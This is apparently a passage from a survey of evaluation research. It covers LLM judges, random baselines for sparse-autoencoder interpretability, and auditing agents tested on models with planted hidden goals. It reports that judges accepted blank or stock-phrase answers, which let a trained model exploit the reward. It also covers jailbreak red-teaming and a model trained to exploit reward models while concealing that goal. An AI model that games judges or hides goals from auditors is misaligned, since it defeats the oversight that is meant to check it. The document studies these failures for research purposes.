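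Scope edits widen the range of situations that a claim covers. Strength edits leave the range alone but make the claim more definite.

| Edit | Kind | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | Scope | 44.5% |
| Extension to a neighbouring domain | Scope | 44.5% |
| Single observation restated as a standing property | Scope | 35.8% |
| Wider population | Scope | 29.9% |
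| Removal of a stated condition | Strength | 37.9% |
| Added intensifier, such as "substantially" | Strength | 23.5% |
| Removal of a hedge, such as "may" | Strength | 21.0% |

On average, judges changed their verdict after 38.3% of scope edits and 26.2% of strength edits. The 95% interval for the difference is 5 to 19 points. All seven judges changed their verdict more often after scope edits, although for Llama 4 Scout the difference was only 0.3 points. Edit size doesn't explain the difference, since both kinds of edit changed the length by a median of about 5%.

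The most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict after 56.1% of the real changes. It was also the least repeatable, giving the same grade to the same claim only 41% of the time, so selecting a judge for repeatability would have ruled it out. Because its grades vary this much, some of its changed verdicts may be noise, but it changed only 8.3% of its verdicts after harmless edits, which limits how many could be.

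These results have several limits. If a judge lowers its grade after an edit without crossing the cutoff, R counts a miss. The figure for S covers only changes in format, register and clause order, because the annotators could not agree that longer wordings left the claims unchanged. All seven judges were small, fast or inexpensive models, so the results may not apply to the strongest ones. The abstract states that scope and strength respond in opposite ways when a model is told to be accurate, but the body of the paper marks that experiment as not measured.

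### Verdicts that don't follow the rubric

Many evaluators give a judge a rubric, a list of criteria to score before it reaches an overall verdict. This seems to make the verdict easier to trust if the verdict depends on the scores. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does, using Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. Four judges compared pairs of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict.

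Feuer and colleagues fitted equations that predicted the overall verdict from the five scores, including versions with squared terms and products. The equations left 26% of the variation in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 52% for QwQ-32B with reasoning switched on. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, they left 71% unexplained with reasoning and as much as 90% without.

Unexplained variation isn't necessarily error, because the prompt told judges to consider how much each criterion mattered for the subject. A judge that did this might weight correctness heavily for a mathematics question and style heavily for a poem, and one equation for all questions would miss that. The software also recorded "no preference" when it could not extract a score, which would add noise. Still, someone who reads the five scores as the reasons for a DeepSeek verdict would usually be mistaken, or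 would at least need to know the weights.

The criteria also overlapped heavily, with rank correlations often above 0.93. Better models may be better in every respect, so human scores of the same answers would help show how much of the overlap comes from the judge.

None of this is visible in the published ranking. Arena-Hard Auto converts the verdicts into wins and losses and then into a rating for each model. After this conversion, the five criteria explain almost all of the variation. Combining hundreds of verdicts removes much of the random noise but not any systematic bias.

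### Answers with no content

In all these experiments, the judges received real answers. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a judge that rewarded responses containing no solution. They were training a model with rewards from Qwen2.5-72B, which compared each response with a reference answer and returned yes or no. The training collapsed as the model started to produce only short opening phrases, which the judge rewarded.

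Zhao and colleagues then tested ten such responses on five sets of questions. The responses, all of which a correct judge would reject, included a blank space, punctuation marks and stock openings such as "Solution".

| Judge | Kappa with human labels on ordinary answers | Content-free answers accepted, average | Highest rate for one response on one collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
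| Llama 3 70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.73 | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o agree with people almost equally well, but one accepts more than four times as many content-free answers as the other. The agreement scores (kappa) come from 500 responses that a language model wrote as genuine attempts, so they don't measure how a judge handles a blank answer. A blank is outside the method's scope because the method assumes an attempted answer, but the judge still gives it a definite verdict.

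How often the failure occurs also depends on the questions. Claude 4 accepted a blank space as a correct answer to none of the general questions in one collection, but to 57.7% of those in MATH, a set of high-school mathematics problems. A test using only those general questions would have missed the failure.

When the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, saw the response and the reference answer but not the question, its acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. With the question present, the judge may solve the problem itself, find that its solution matches the reference, and approve without giving the response much weight. Removing the question helped much less on open-ended reasoning questions, where the rate fell from 62.3% to 50.1%. Judges also often need to see such questions to recognise a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference.

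Within the Qwen2.5 family, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters best combined few false acceptances with good agreement with people. The false-acceptance rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion parameters, so larger models were not safer. The smallest model accepted the fewest content-free answers, but its agreement with people was low, with a kappa of only 0.10.

Training can largely fix this fault. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it as wrong. They trained Master-RM-7B on these and 160,000 ordinary examples. The model rejected almost every content-free response in the test, none of which was in its training data, and its judgments still agreed with people's.

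*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) used another kind of input with a known answer, a pair of identical texts, for which the only sensible verdict is a tie. Llama-3.1-8B returned a tie on all 40 pairs of ordinary text. When both answers were empty or contained only spaces, it picked a winner all 80 times. The combined error rate of 67% describes neither case. The 80 calls repeated two prompts at temperature 0, so they show that the fault exists but are weak evidence of how common it is.

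Newer judges did better on identical texts. Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.6-35B returned a tie on all 102 pairs under each of two instructions. But a judge can pass this test by returning ties too readily. When Usami and colleagues told Qwen2.5-32B to be strict, it chose the better of two different answers only 58.8% of the time, compared with 82.4% under the neutral instruction. Its wrong choices fell from 35 to 16 out of 204, while its ties rose from 1 to 67. Whether the strict instruction is better depends on how harmful a missed difference is compared with a wrong choice.

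A judge can also do well on average but poorly on one type of question. On another 485 pairs, 80% of Qwen3.5-35B's verdicts under the strict instruction matched the source labels, but only 38% did on questions that tested whether an answer followed precise instructions.

### Safety judges on red-teaming outputs

Red-teaming means attacking a model to find out whether it will produce harmful content. Researchers usually rely on a judge to decide whether an attack succeeded. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines three distribution shifts between the outputs used to validate such judges and the outputs they assess in red-teaming. Attacks can distort a model's writing, each attacked model has its own style, and some kinds of harm, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to recognise than explicit violence.

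The researchers attacked four open models with 100 harmful requests and five types of attack. They compared human labels with the verdicts of four specialised safety judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs for each combination of model and attack, the judges' accuracy was often close to the 50% expected from guessing. For unmodified requests, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's outputs and 58% of Gemma-27B's.

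Moving the cutoff would not help much, because JailJudge's AUC on Llama-3.1-8B's outputs ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across attacks (0.5 is chance). Three judges had reported overall accuracies between 51% and 59%. On a balanced set, Youden's J is twice the accuracy minus one, so these judges have a J of 0.02 to 0.18. A correction based on error rates from easier material would be badly wrong here.

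These figures apply to a selected group of outputs. To save labelling costs, the researchers first ran another judge, StrongREJECT, and sent only the outputs it flagged to human labellers. The labellers considered 1,437 of them harmful and 5,205 harmless, so StrongREJECT was right about only 22%. Because it had wrongly flagged every harmless output in the sample, other judges with similar weaknesses would probably do poorly on the sample too.

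Labelling only the outputs that StrongREJECT flags could greatly change a judge's measured accuracy. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are plain refusals that every judge classifies correctly. StrongREJECT flags the other 100, and a second judge classifies 55 of those correctly. The second judge's accuracy is then 55% on the labelled outputs and 95.5% on all 1,000. The study has no human labels for unflagged outputs, so the judges' accuracy on all the attacked models' outputs is unknown.

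The labels also add some uncertainty. People rated whether the model complied with the request, even if its content was factually wrong or would not work. A judge that looks for usable harmful content could legitimately disagree with these labels.

The judge's low accuracy still matters because red-teaming results depend on which outputs it flags. Researchers commonly count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of its outputs, so an attack that generates many outputs has more chances to trigger a false alarm. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flags that were correct.

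That correction is rough. If a request produced five flagged outputs and each had an independent 25% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one was harmful would be 76%, but simple multiplication would give 25%. The correction also ignores harmful outputs that the judge missed, so it can only lower a success rate. It is good evidence that the reported rates are inflated, but weak evidence of exactly how much or of the new order of the attacks.

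### What a panel of judges adds

One remedy for a doubtful verdict is to ask several judges and take the majority, which works well if their errors are independent. If five such judges are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time.

Yang and colleagues measured how far real panels depart from independence. They used a model in which the chance of a correct verdict varies from item to item. This chance follows a beta distribution with parameters

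α = ps and β = (1 − p)s, where s = 1/ρ − 1

Here p is the accuracy of a single judge and ρ is the correlation between judges' errors. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.7, the majority of five judges is correct 81% of the time, compared with 80% for one judge. When Yang and colleagues sampled the same judge repeatedly, they found correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models. On LLMBar, their formula predicted the accuracy of panels of repeated samples with a median error of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 7.8 points when the judges were assumed to be independent.

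Combining different models helped less than it would have if their errors were independent. The safety judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* came from different developers, yet on some requests they were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. When all the other judges were wrong about an output, the remaining judge was right only 17% to 30% of the time, far below its usual accuracy. Keeping only the 41 requests on which judges did best raised average accuracy to 70%, but the researchers chose those requests using the same labels they used to measure accuracy, so the figure is probably too high.

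Combining step-by-step reasoning with voting can make a judge worse. When Zhao and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B to reason step by step and took the majority of five verdicts, the share of content-free answers it accepted on grade-school arithmetic rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. The researchers changed both at once, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reasoning or the voting caused the rise.

Debate between judges produced more promising results. When Yang and colleagues paired the weak Qwen3-1.7B with much stronger judges for up to three rounds, accuracy rose by about 30 points between the first round and the final decision. But the software counted any opening verdict it couldn't read as a vote for the first answer, and didn't log how often this happened. Some of the gain may have come from those judges giving readable verdicts in later rounds.

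### Why some studies find judges adequate

Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They tested 37 general models with five types of prompt on 534 items in eight categories. The tasks included spotting harmful advice, personal information and phishing text, and checking an answer against a factual reference. GPT-4o, several open models with at least 32 billion parameters and a few smaller ones agreed closely with the human labels. Biskupski and Kleber consider such judges a viable alternative to people for basic quality and security checks.

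Biskupski and Kleber's result is credible for the tasks they tested. To stay in the study, most larger models needed an F1 score above 0.9, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of true cases found. A judge that flagged everything in a balanced set would score only 0.67. However, one person supplied all the labels, and the successful and failed attacks in the red-teaming category totaled only 34 items. Biskupski and Kleber also picked the best combinations of model and prompt from a large field, partly using items from the final test, which tends to inflate the winners' scores.

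The safety results don't directly contradict each other. Biskupski and Kleber chose roughly equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable outputs and mainly tested general models with a prompt written for each task. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested specialised classifiers on outputs that had already triggered another judge. The judges, prompts and difficulty of the items all differed, so we can't tell from these two studies how much each factor contributed to the difference in results.

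A judge's record on one task is a poor guide to its performance on another. GPT-4o was among the best judges on Biskupski and Kleber's basic checks, and its agreement with people reached a kappa of 0.90 when Zhao and colleagues gave it a reference answer. But Norman and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.309 for GPT-4o on JudgeBench, which requires a judge to work out which answer to a hard question is correct. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.875 on the same items, so a stronger model can do this task. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

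AI judges can compare programs very accurately when the tasks are well defined. Usami and colleagues wrote 96 small programming tasks and checked every permitted input, so they knew which programs were equivalent and which were faulty. All three judges they tested returned a tie for every pair of equivalent programs. GPT-oss-120b chose the correct program over the faulty one every time, and Qwen3.8 did so in at least 95% of comparisons. These programs came from only eight simple templates, and larger software would be a harder test.

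What a judge sees also matters. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied the information given to three judges on seven benchmarks. This information mattered more than the choice of judge, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. The researchers also had a system revise its answers using feedback from a judge that could not see the material the answers had to be consistent with. On question answering and instruction following, the final answers were worse than the originals.

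Extra information can also cause errors if the judge relies on it too much. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges could tell that a document was out of date when they also had a record to consult. Gaps in the record made judges miss faults they had caught from the texts alone. With a warning that the record was incomplete, Gemini and GPT-5.5 recovered most or all of these faults, and Claude recovered seven of the eight it had lost. But false alarms also returned to about their earlier level, which suggests that these judges had switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, instead of weighing both for each item. Gemma caught at most 5 of the 24 faults hidden by gaps, however the researchers presented the incomplete record.

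## Comparisons with random baselines in automated interpretability

Controlled edits can test LLM judges because people can usually tell whether an edit improved or worsened an answer. Explanations of a neural network's internal parts are harder to check because there are no known correct explanations to compare them with. Researchers instead score an explanation by how well it predicts when the part is active. To check whether a high score reflects something the network learned, they can run the same method on a null baseline, a comparison case designed to lack the property in question, such as a network with random weights.

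### How a feature gets its score

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers represents every token as a list of numbers, the activations. A single number in the list often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) therefore rewrites the list h as a sum of a few directions:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

h ≈ W_dec z + b_dec

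Here z holds one value per feature, and f sets most of these values to zero. The encoder weights W_enc determine which texts activate a feature. The feature's column in the decoder W_dec is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Training adjusts W_enc and W_dec to bring the reconstruction close to h.

An SAE usually has many more features than the layer has activations. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 73,728 features on a layer of Gemma-2-2B that has 2,304 activations per token. Nobody can label that many features by hand, so language models do it. The pipeline in that study is typical:

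1. For each sampled feature, software collects up to 15 of the passages that activate it most strongly.
2. GPT-4o-mini reads them and writes a short description, such as "terms related to measurements and quantities".
3. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini reads the description and 100 test passages, half of which activate the feature, and predicts which ones do.
4. The share of correct predictions is the score, so guessing gives about 0.5.

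Other pipelines change the third step. In fuzzing, the second model receives passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. In simulation, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023, the second model predicts the activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

The score measures only whether a description predicts activations, so treating a high score as evidence of learning is an assumption of the method. A feature that responds only to the word "file" can be described almost perfectly, and such a feature can exist in any network that represents "file" consistently.

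### Networks with random weights

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number, so it found brain regions whose signal appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any analysis that returns an explanation of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Correcting for the number of tests removes the simplest cases, but it doesn't help when an effect is far above chance and just as large in a random network.

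In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in SAEs. They took trained language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared each with four variants. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token at the network's input.

| Variant | What it keeps | What is random |
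|---|---|---|
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Architecture, and the mean and variance of each weight matrix | Every weight |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | The same, plus the learned input and output embeddings | All other weights |
| Step 0 | Architecture | The model's actual weights before training |
| Noise control | All other trained weights | The embedding of each token, drawn afresh every time the token occurs |

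Unlike the other controls, the noise control gives a token such as "file" a new embedding at each occurrence, which leaves nothing consistent to describe. In a network with random weights, the token has the same embedding every time, so a feature can still respond to it.

Heap and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each variant and layer, sampled 100 features from each SAE, and had Llama 3.1 70B write and score explanations of them. In the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. In many settings, the SAEs also reconstructed the activations of both kinds of network about equally well.

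The overlap between the scores of trained and randomised networks depends on model size. In the smallest Pythia models, the randomised networks scored lower than the trained ones, and Anthropic had found in 2023 that scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. The gap narrowed as models grew, which is worrying for anyone who audits large models, but the largest network in this experiment is small by current standards.

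### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues asked a different question. They kept the trained network and fixed part of the SAE at random values, to see whether good scores show that the SAE itself learned meaningful features. Their three baselines work as follows:

- The frozen decoder keeps every feature's direction at its random starting value, while the encoder learns when to activate it.
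- The soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, but only while its cosine similarity with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or above. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.
- The frozen encoder fixes the weights that determine which texts activate each feature. Only the activation threshold and the decoder learn.

Besides reconstruction and interpretability, they ran two practical tests. Probing picks the single feature that best separates texts with and without a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measures how accurately it does so. Causal editing copies feature values from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". After a successful edit, the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language Parisians speak. The editing score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving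 the other facts unchanged.

The headline comparison puts the baselines at 0.87 against 0.90 for full training on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But the last two figures come from different baselines, as the full results for one type of SAE show:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
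| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. No single baseline matches full training on every test. The frozen decoder nearly matches it on probing but scores 0.17 lower on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder matches it on editing but scores 0.06 lower on probing.

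The soft-frozen decoder can also learn more than its name suggests. Suppose d is a feature's random starting direction and t is a useful direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. The direction 0.8d + 0.6t has a cosine of exactly 0.8 with d, so the rule permits it, and its cosine with t is 0.6. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues prove that a feature has practically no chance of starting with a cosine of 0.8 or more to any given direction, which rules out close alignment but not substantial partial alignment. A stricter limit of 0.95 allows a cosine of only about 0.31 with t. Under that limit, probing fell to 0.637 and editing to 0.681, so much of the performance remained.

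For interpretability scores, the frozen encoder is the more relevant baseline. An explanation predicts when a feature activates, and the encoder can still learn this with either kind of frozen decoder. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder instead, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. Even this baseline still reflects learning, because its input comes from a trained network, and a random combination of meaningful activations can itself be meaningful.

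Across three layers in two models, full training was significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three training runs per setting, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two methods are equal. In two of the three layers, every editing score was between 0.48 and 0.54. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, since it would fail completely on the target fact and succeed completely on the others. Those layers therefore provide little evidence about whether the baselines can edit.

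Another experiment in the study avoids these difficulties because its correct answer is known. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations, each the sum of about 20 of 3,200 known directions. In the version where some directions occurred much more often than others, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them frequent ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is not enough to show that an SAE has found the right features, although real activations may be structured differently.

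### Scoring without the explanation

A random baseline can also replace the explanation. If a scorer does as well without the explanation as with it, the score can't be evidence about the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) applied this idea to the test passages that public pipelines use.

The clearest case comes from Neuronpedia, a website that stores SAE features with their explanations and scores. Its older fuzzing tests use 17-token passages cut around the point where the feature is most active. The peak is therefore the ninth token, at the centre, in 91.3% of activating passages, and the marks nearly always include it. In passages that don't activate the feature, the software almost never marks the centre token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the centre token is marked had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.979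 over 500 features, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanations.

Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens its software marked, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the code and had to infer which version had run. If the marks on non-activating passages fell at random positions, the centre rule would score 0.880, and its advantage would no longer be statistically clear. A second shortcut doesn't depend on this inference. The software marks only strongly active tokens in activating passages, but bases the number of marks in other passages on all active tokens. Non-activating passages therefore average 3.6 marks, compared with 1.9 in activating passages, and a rule that only counts marks scored 0.969.

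Simulation tests can have a similar flaw. OpenAI's 2023 data lists each neuron's five most active passages first. A rule that predicts activity throughout those five passages and nowhere else had an average correlation of 0.227 with the true activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions. GPT-4 did not see the order, so it can't have used this shortcut. But a score of 0.160 still establishes little, because a predictor can exceed it without knowing which words in a passage activate the neuron.

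Language models don't necessarily use a shortcut that exists in the data. For each of three scorers, Chen found 16 passages where the centre rule gives the wrong answer. Each scorer accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 activating passages and rejected all 5 others, so the scorers rarely followed the rule. The samples are small, and Chen could not determine whether the number of marks influences the scorers.

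Chen then cut new passages at random offsets, which removes the position cue, and tested each scorer with the right explanation and with one from another feature. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, reached a correlation of 0.331 when given the right explanations and 0.013 when given the shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.194 and 0.019, so both scorers clearly used the explanations. Jev scored lower on the new passages than on Neuronpedia's, where it averaged 0.478 for the same 49 features, but it ranked the features similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The new passages also differed in length and composition, so the loss of the position cue may not account for the whole drop. The evidence casts more doubt on the level of published scores than on how they rank features, though with only 49 features and one scorer, some reordering remains possible.

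Training a scorer on such data is riskier. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's passages without any explanations, and it achieved 83% of the score of the same model trained with explanations.

### Structure that comes from the text

Some researchers replied to Heap and colleagues that the random networks scored highly for a simple reason. One commenter in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, a forum discussion of the result, said that SAEs on random networks still find features that activate on a single token, which are the easiest to explain. Anthropic's 2023 study had found the same kind of features in its random one-layer model, including ones for "span" and "file". The remaining features responded to seemingly arbitrary sets of contexts, and the researchers couldn't make sense of most of them. Someone who read the features could therefore see a difference that an average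 score may hide.

Heap and colleagues' own measurements support this account. For each feature, they calculated the entropy of its activation over different tokens:

H = −Σ p_i log p_i

Here p_i is token i's share of the feature's total activation on its strongest examples. A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to ten has an entropy of log 10, or about 2.3. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if features became more abstract. In randomised networks, it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way.

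Heap and colleagues also show how a random network can pass on structure from its input. Language is sparse, in that most words and concepts are absent from most passages. Suppose an input x is a sum of a few underlying features z, so that x = Dz apart from some noise. A layer with random weights W turns this into Wx = (WD)z. The directions have changed, but the same few features still generate the data, so an SAE may be able to recover them. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, and in toy experiments a random two-layer network seemed to make some data even sparser. They leave open whether preserving structure or adding it matters more in random transformers.

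An explanation of a random network can therefore be true. "Activates on the word *file*" may describe the feature exactly, but its high score isn't evidence of learning. Equal average scores for a trained network and a random baseline also don't show that their features are equally good, because the score may miss whatever distinguishes them. Heap and colleagues explicitly decline to claim that SAEs learn nothing beyond what a random network contains, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs.

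Simple features can matter in a trained network too. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) reports that removing single-token features from Gemma-2-2B damaged the model's output for the token under study more than removing other features of similar strength at the same positions. The other features might matter more for other tokens, so this doesn't show that single-token features matter more in general. But it is a reason not to discard a feature just because a random network has a similar one.

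### How uninformative explanations can pass

Randomisation checks became popular before SAEs, as a test of attribution maps. These maps highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led an image classifier to its answer. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed randomising the classifier's layers one after another, starting at the output, and checking whether the map changes. If the map stays the same, it presumably doesn't depend on what the classifier learned.

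Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that this test can reward useless maps. It measures how similar the maps are before and after randomisation, with a lower similarity counting as better. The usual similarity formula, SSIM, contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If both maps are independent random noise, their covariance is zero on average and the factor is close to zero. Pure noise thus gets an excellent result, although it contains no information about the network.

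The check can also penalise good maps. Randomising the later layers leaves the earlier ones intact, and if those don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can make the lake relevant. A faithful map should therefore not highlight the lake before or after randomisation. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of one such network, its outputs remained strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should also have remained similar. Guided Backpropagation and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation did badly on the randomisation check, but they were better than several methods that did well on it at identifying the parts of a picture whose removal changed the classifier's answer.

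Noise produces a spurious difference between trained and random networks, so it doesn't undermine Heap and colleagues' main result, which was that they found too little difference. It does matter for any new metric proposed as an improvement. In Heap and colleagues' data, for example, the networks at step 0 differed from the trained ones in the overall size of their SAE activations, probably because training changes the scale of the weights. A metric that responded only to scale would separate the two perfectly without measuring meaning. The re-randomised variants guard against this by matching the mean and variance of the trained weights.

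An explanation also needs to do more than beat a random network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well. If so, all of them might beat the random baseline, and the comparison wouldn't show which one is right.

### Measures that separate trained from random networks

Token entropy is the simplest candidate for measuring how abstract a network's features are, but it does not work on its own. The noise control's features responded to no token in particular, so their entropy was consistently high, and ranking networks by entropy would place the control among the most abstract. Entropy is more useful when combined with the explanation score, because the noise control's explanations score near chance.

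Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measure whether a feature reappears when an SAE is retrained from a different random start. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted a feature as present in another SAE if that SAE had a direction with cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. When they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most features were unstable. Explanations of the random network's features could still get high scores, so measuring stability revealed a difference between the trained and random networks that the explanation score did not.

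Low stability doesn't prove that a network is random, however. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), fewer than 4% of features in trained models had a unique match in a second SAE at the same threshold of 0.7. The models, SAEs and matching rules differed between the studies, though Gerasimov and colleagues found that one-to-one matching made almost no difference to their results. A stability score therefore needs to be compared with the score from a random network that has the same architecture and SAE training. In the GPT-2 study, individual unstable features changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space each time.

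A feature that is active on a text may also be inactive on a paraphrase of it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. When they raised the number of features that an SAE may use at once from 32 to 128, the share of rare features that stayed active on the paraphrase fell from 64.5% to 49.7%, while reconstruction improved. Choosing an SAE by reconstruction alone would therefore have meant choosing the less dependable features. Some rare features may legitimately respond to a particular word that the paraphrase removes, so this test suits features whose explanations refer to meaning.

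Random networks do much worse when researchers look for features in a model's activations without an SAE. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports such a search in three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters.

| Model | Average score, trained | Average score, random weights | Features found with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0 of 175 |
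| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 11 of 175 |

Guessing would score 0.5, and the threshold for counting a feature as found was 0.75. The paper attributes the random networks' remaining signal to similarities between the input embeddings, which random layers partly preserve. This is consistent with the explanation for SAEs, but the control used only one random initialisation per model.

Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, try to measure abstractness itself. They calculate how much each position in the text influences a feature and take the entropy of those influences, which is low if one position dominates and high if the feature draws on a wide context. The measure correctly ranked 73–84% of pairs containing one context-dependent and one token-level feature, compared with 50% for guessing. It also showed that, among SAE features used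 to block jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), most of the effective ones depended on position in the text and did not detect harmful intent. An auditor who judged these features only by their effect could easily give them the wrong explanation.

### Agents that run experiments

In the pipelines above, a language model explains a feature from a fixed set of passages. An agent can instead choose its own inputs, observe the activations and revise its explanation. Chen cites Shaham and colleagues (2024) for such agents, and Schwettmann and colleagues (2023) for checking explanations against functions whose correct descriptions are known.

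An agent can run experiments to answer questions that a fixed set of passages cannot. If a feature is active on passages about computer files, the agent can test whether it responds to the word "file" or to the subject by writing about nail files and then about folders and documents. But a correct result would still not show that training produced the feature, since a random network can also have a feature for "file". To check that, the agent would have to run the same experiments on a randomised copy of the network. Testing the agent on functions with known descriptions would measure whether it reaches the right explanation when one exists, but not how often it invents an explanation for a part that has none. The same question about invented explanations arises for auditing agents that use interpretability tools to search a whole model for hidden behaviour.

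## Tests of auditing agents on models with planted flaws

When an auditing agent searches a whole model for hidden behaviour, researchers can't check its report unless they already know what is there, so they plant a flaw. They train a quirk or hidden goal into a model, let the agent investigate without telling it what the flaw is, and compare its report with the truth. This "auditing game" was first played by people. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and to conceal that goal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the goal. Unlike a person who has learned the answer, an agent can start afresh and repeat the test hundreds of times.

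### How an investigation proceeds

An auditing agent forms a hypothesis, calls a tool, reads the result, and then tries again or writes its report. Each step relies on a different assumption. The example here is an AuditBench quirk, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions.

| Step | Example | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The target may favour one country | The true flaw is among the behaviours the agent thinks of |
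| Tool call | The agent asks about disputes between several countries | The target behaves in the test as it would in use |
| Reading | The agent compares the answers | The output reflects the target, not the tool, and the agent can interpret it |
| Report | The agent describes the behaviour and its trigger | The decisive evidence reaches the report, and an agent that found nothing says so |

The grader is usually an LLM judge. It must recognise a correct description in unfamiliar words and reject one that is merely vague.

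### Anthropic's three agents

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) tested three agents on different jobs. The investigator agent played Marks and colleagues' game and could chat with the target, search its training data and inspect its internal features. In one successful run, it used an interpretability tool and found signs that the target recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this with a test. The agent needs only a lead it can check, so it matters less here whether explanations of features are meaningful in general. The key tools for winning were interpretability and semantic search, which finds training data by meaning. Outside auditors usually can't use either tool on a closed model.

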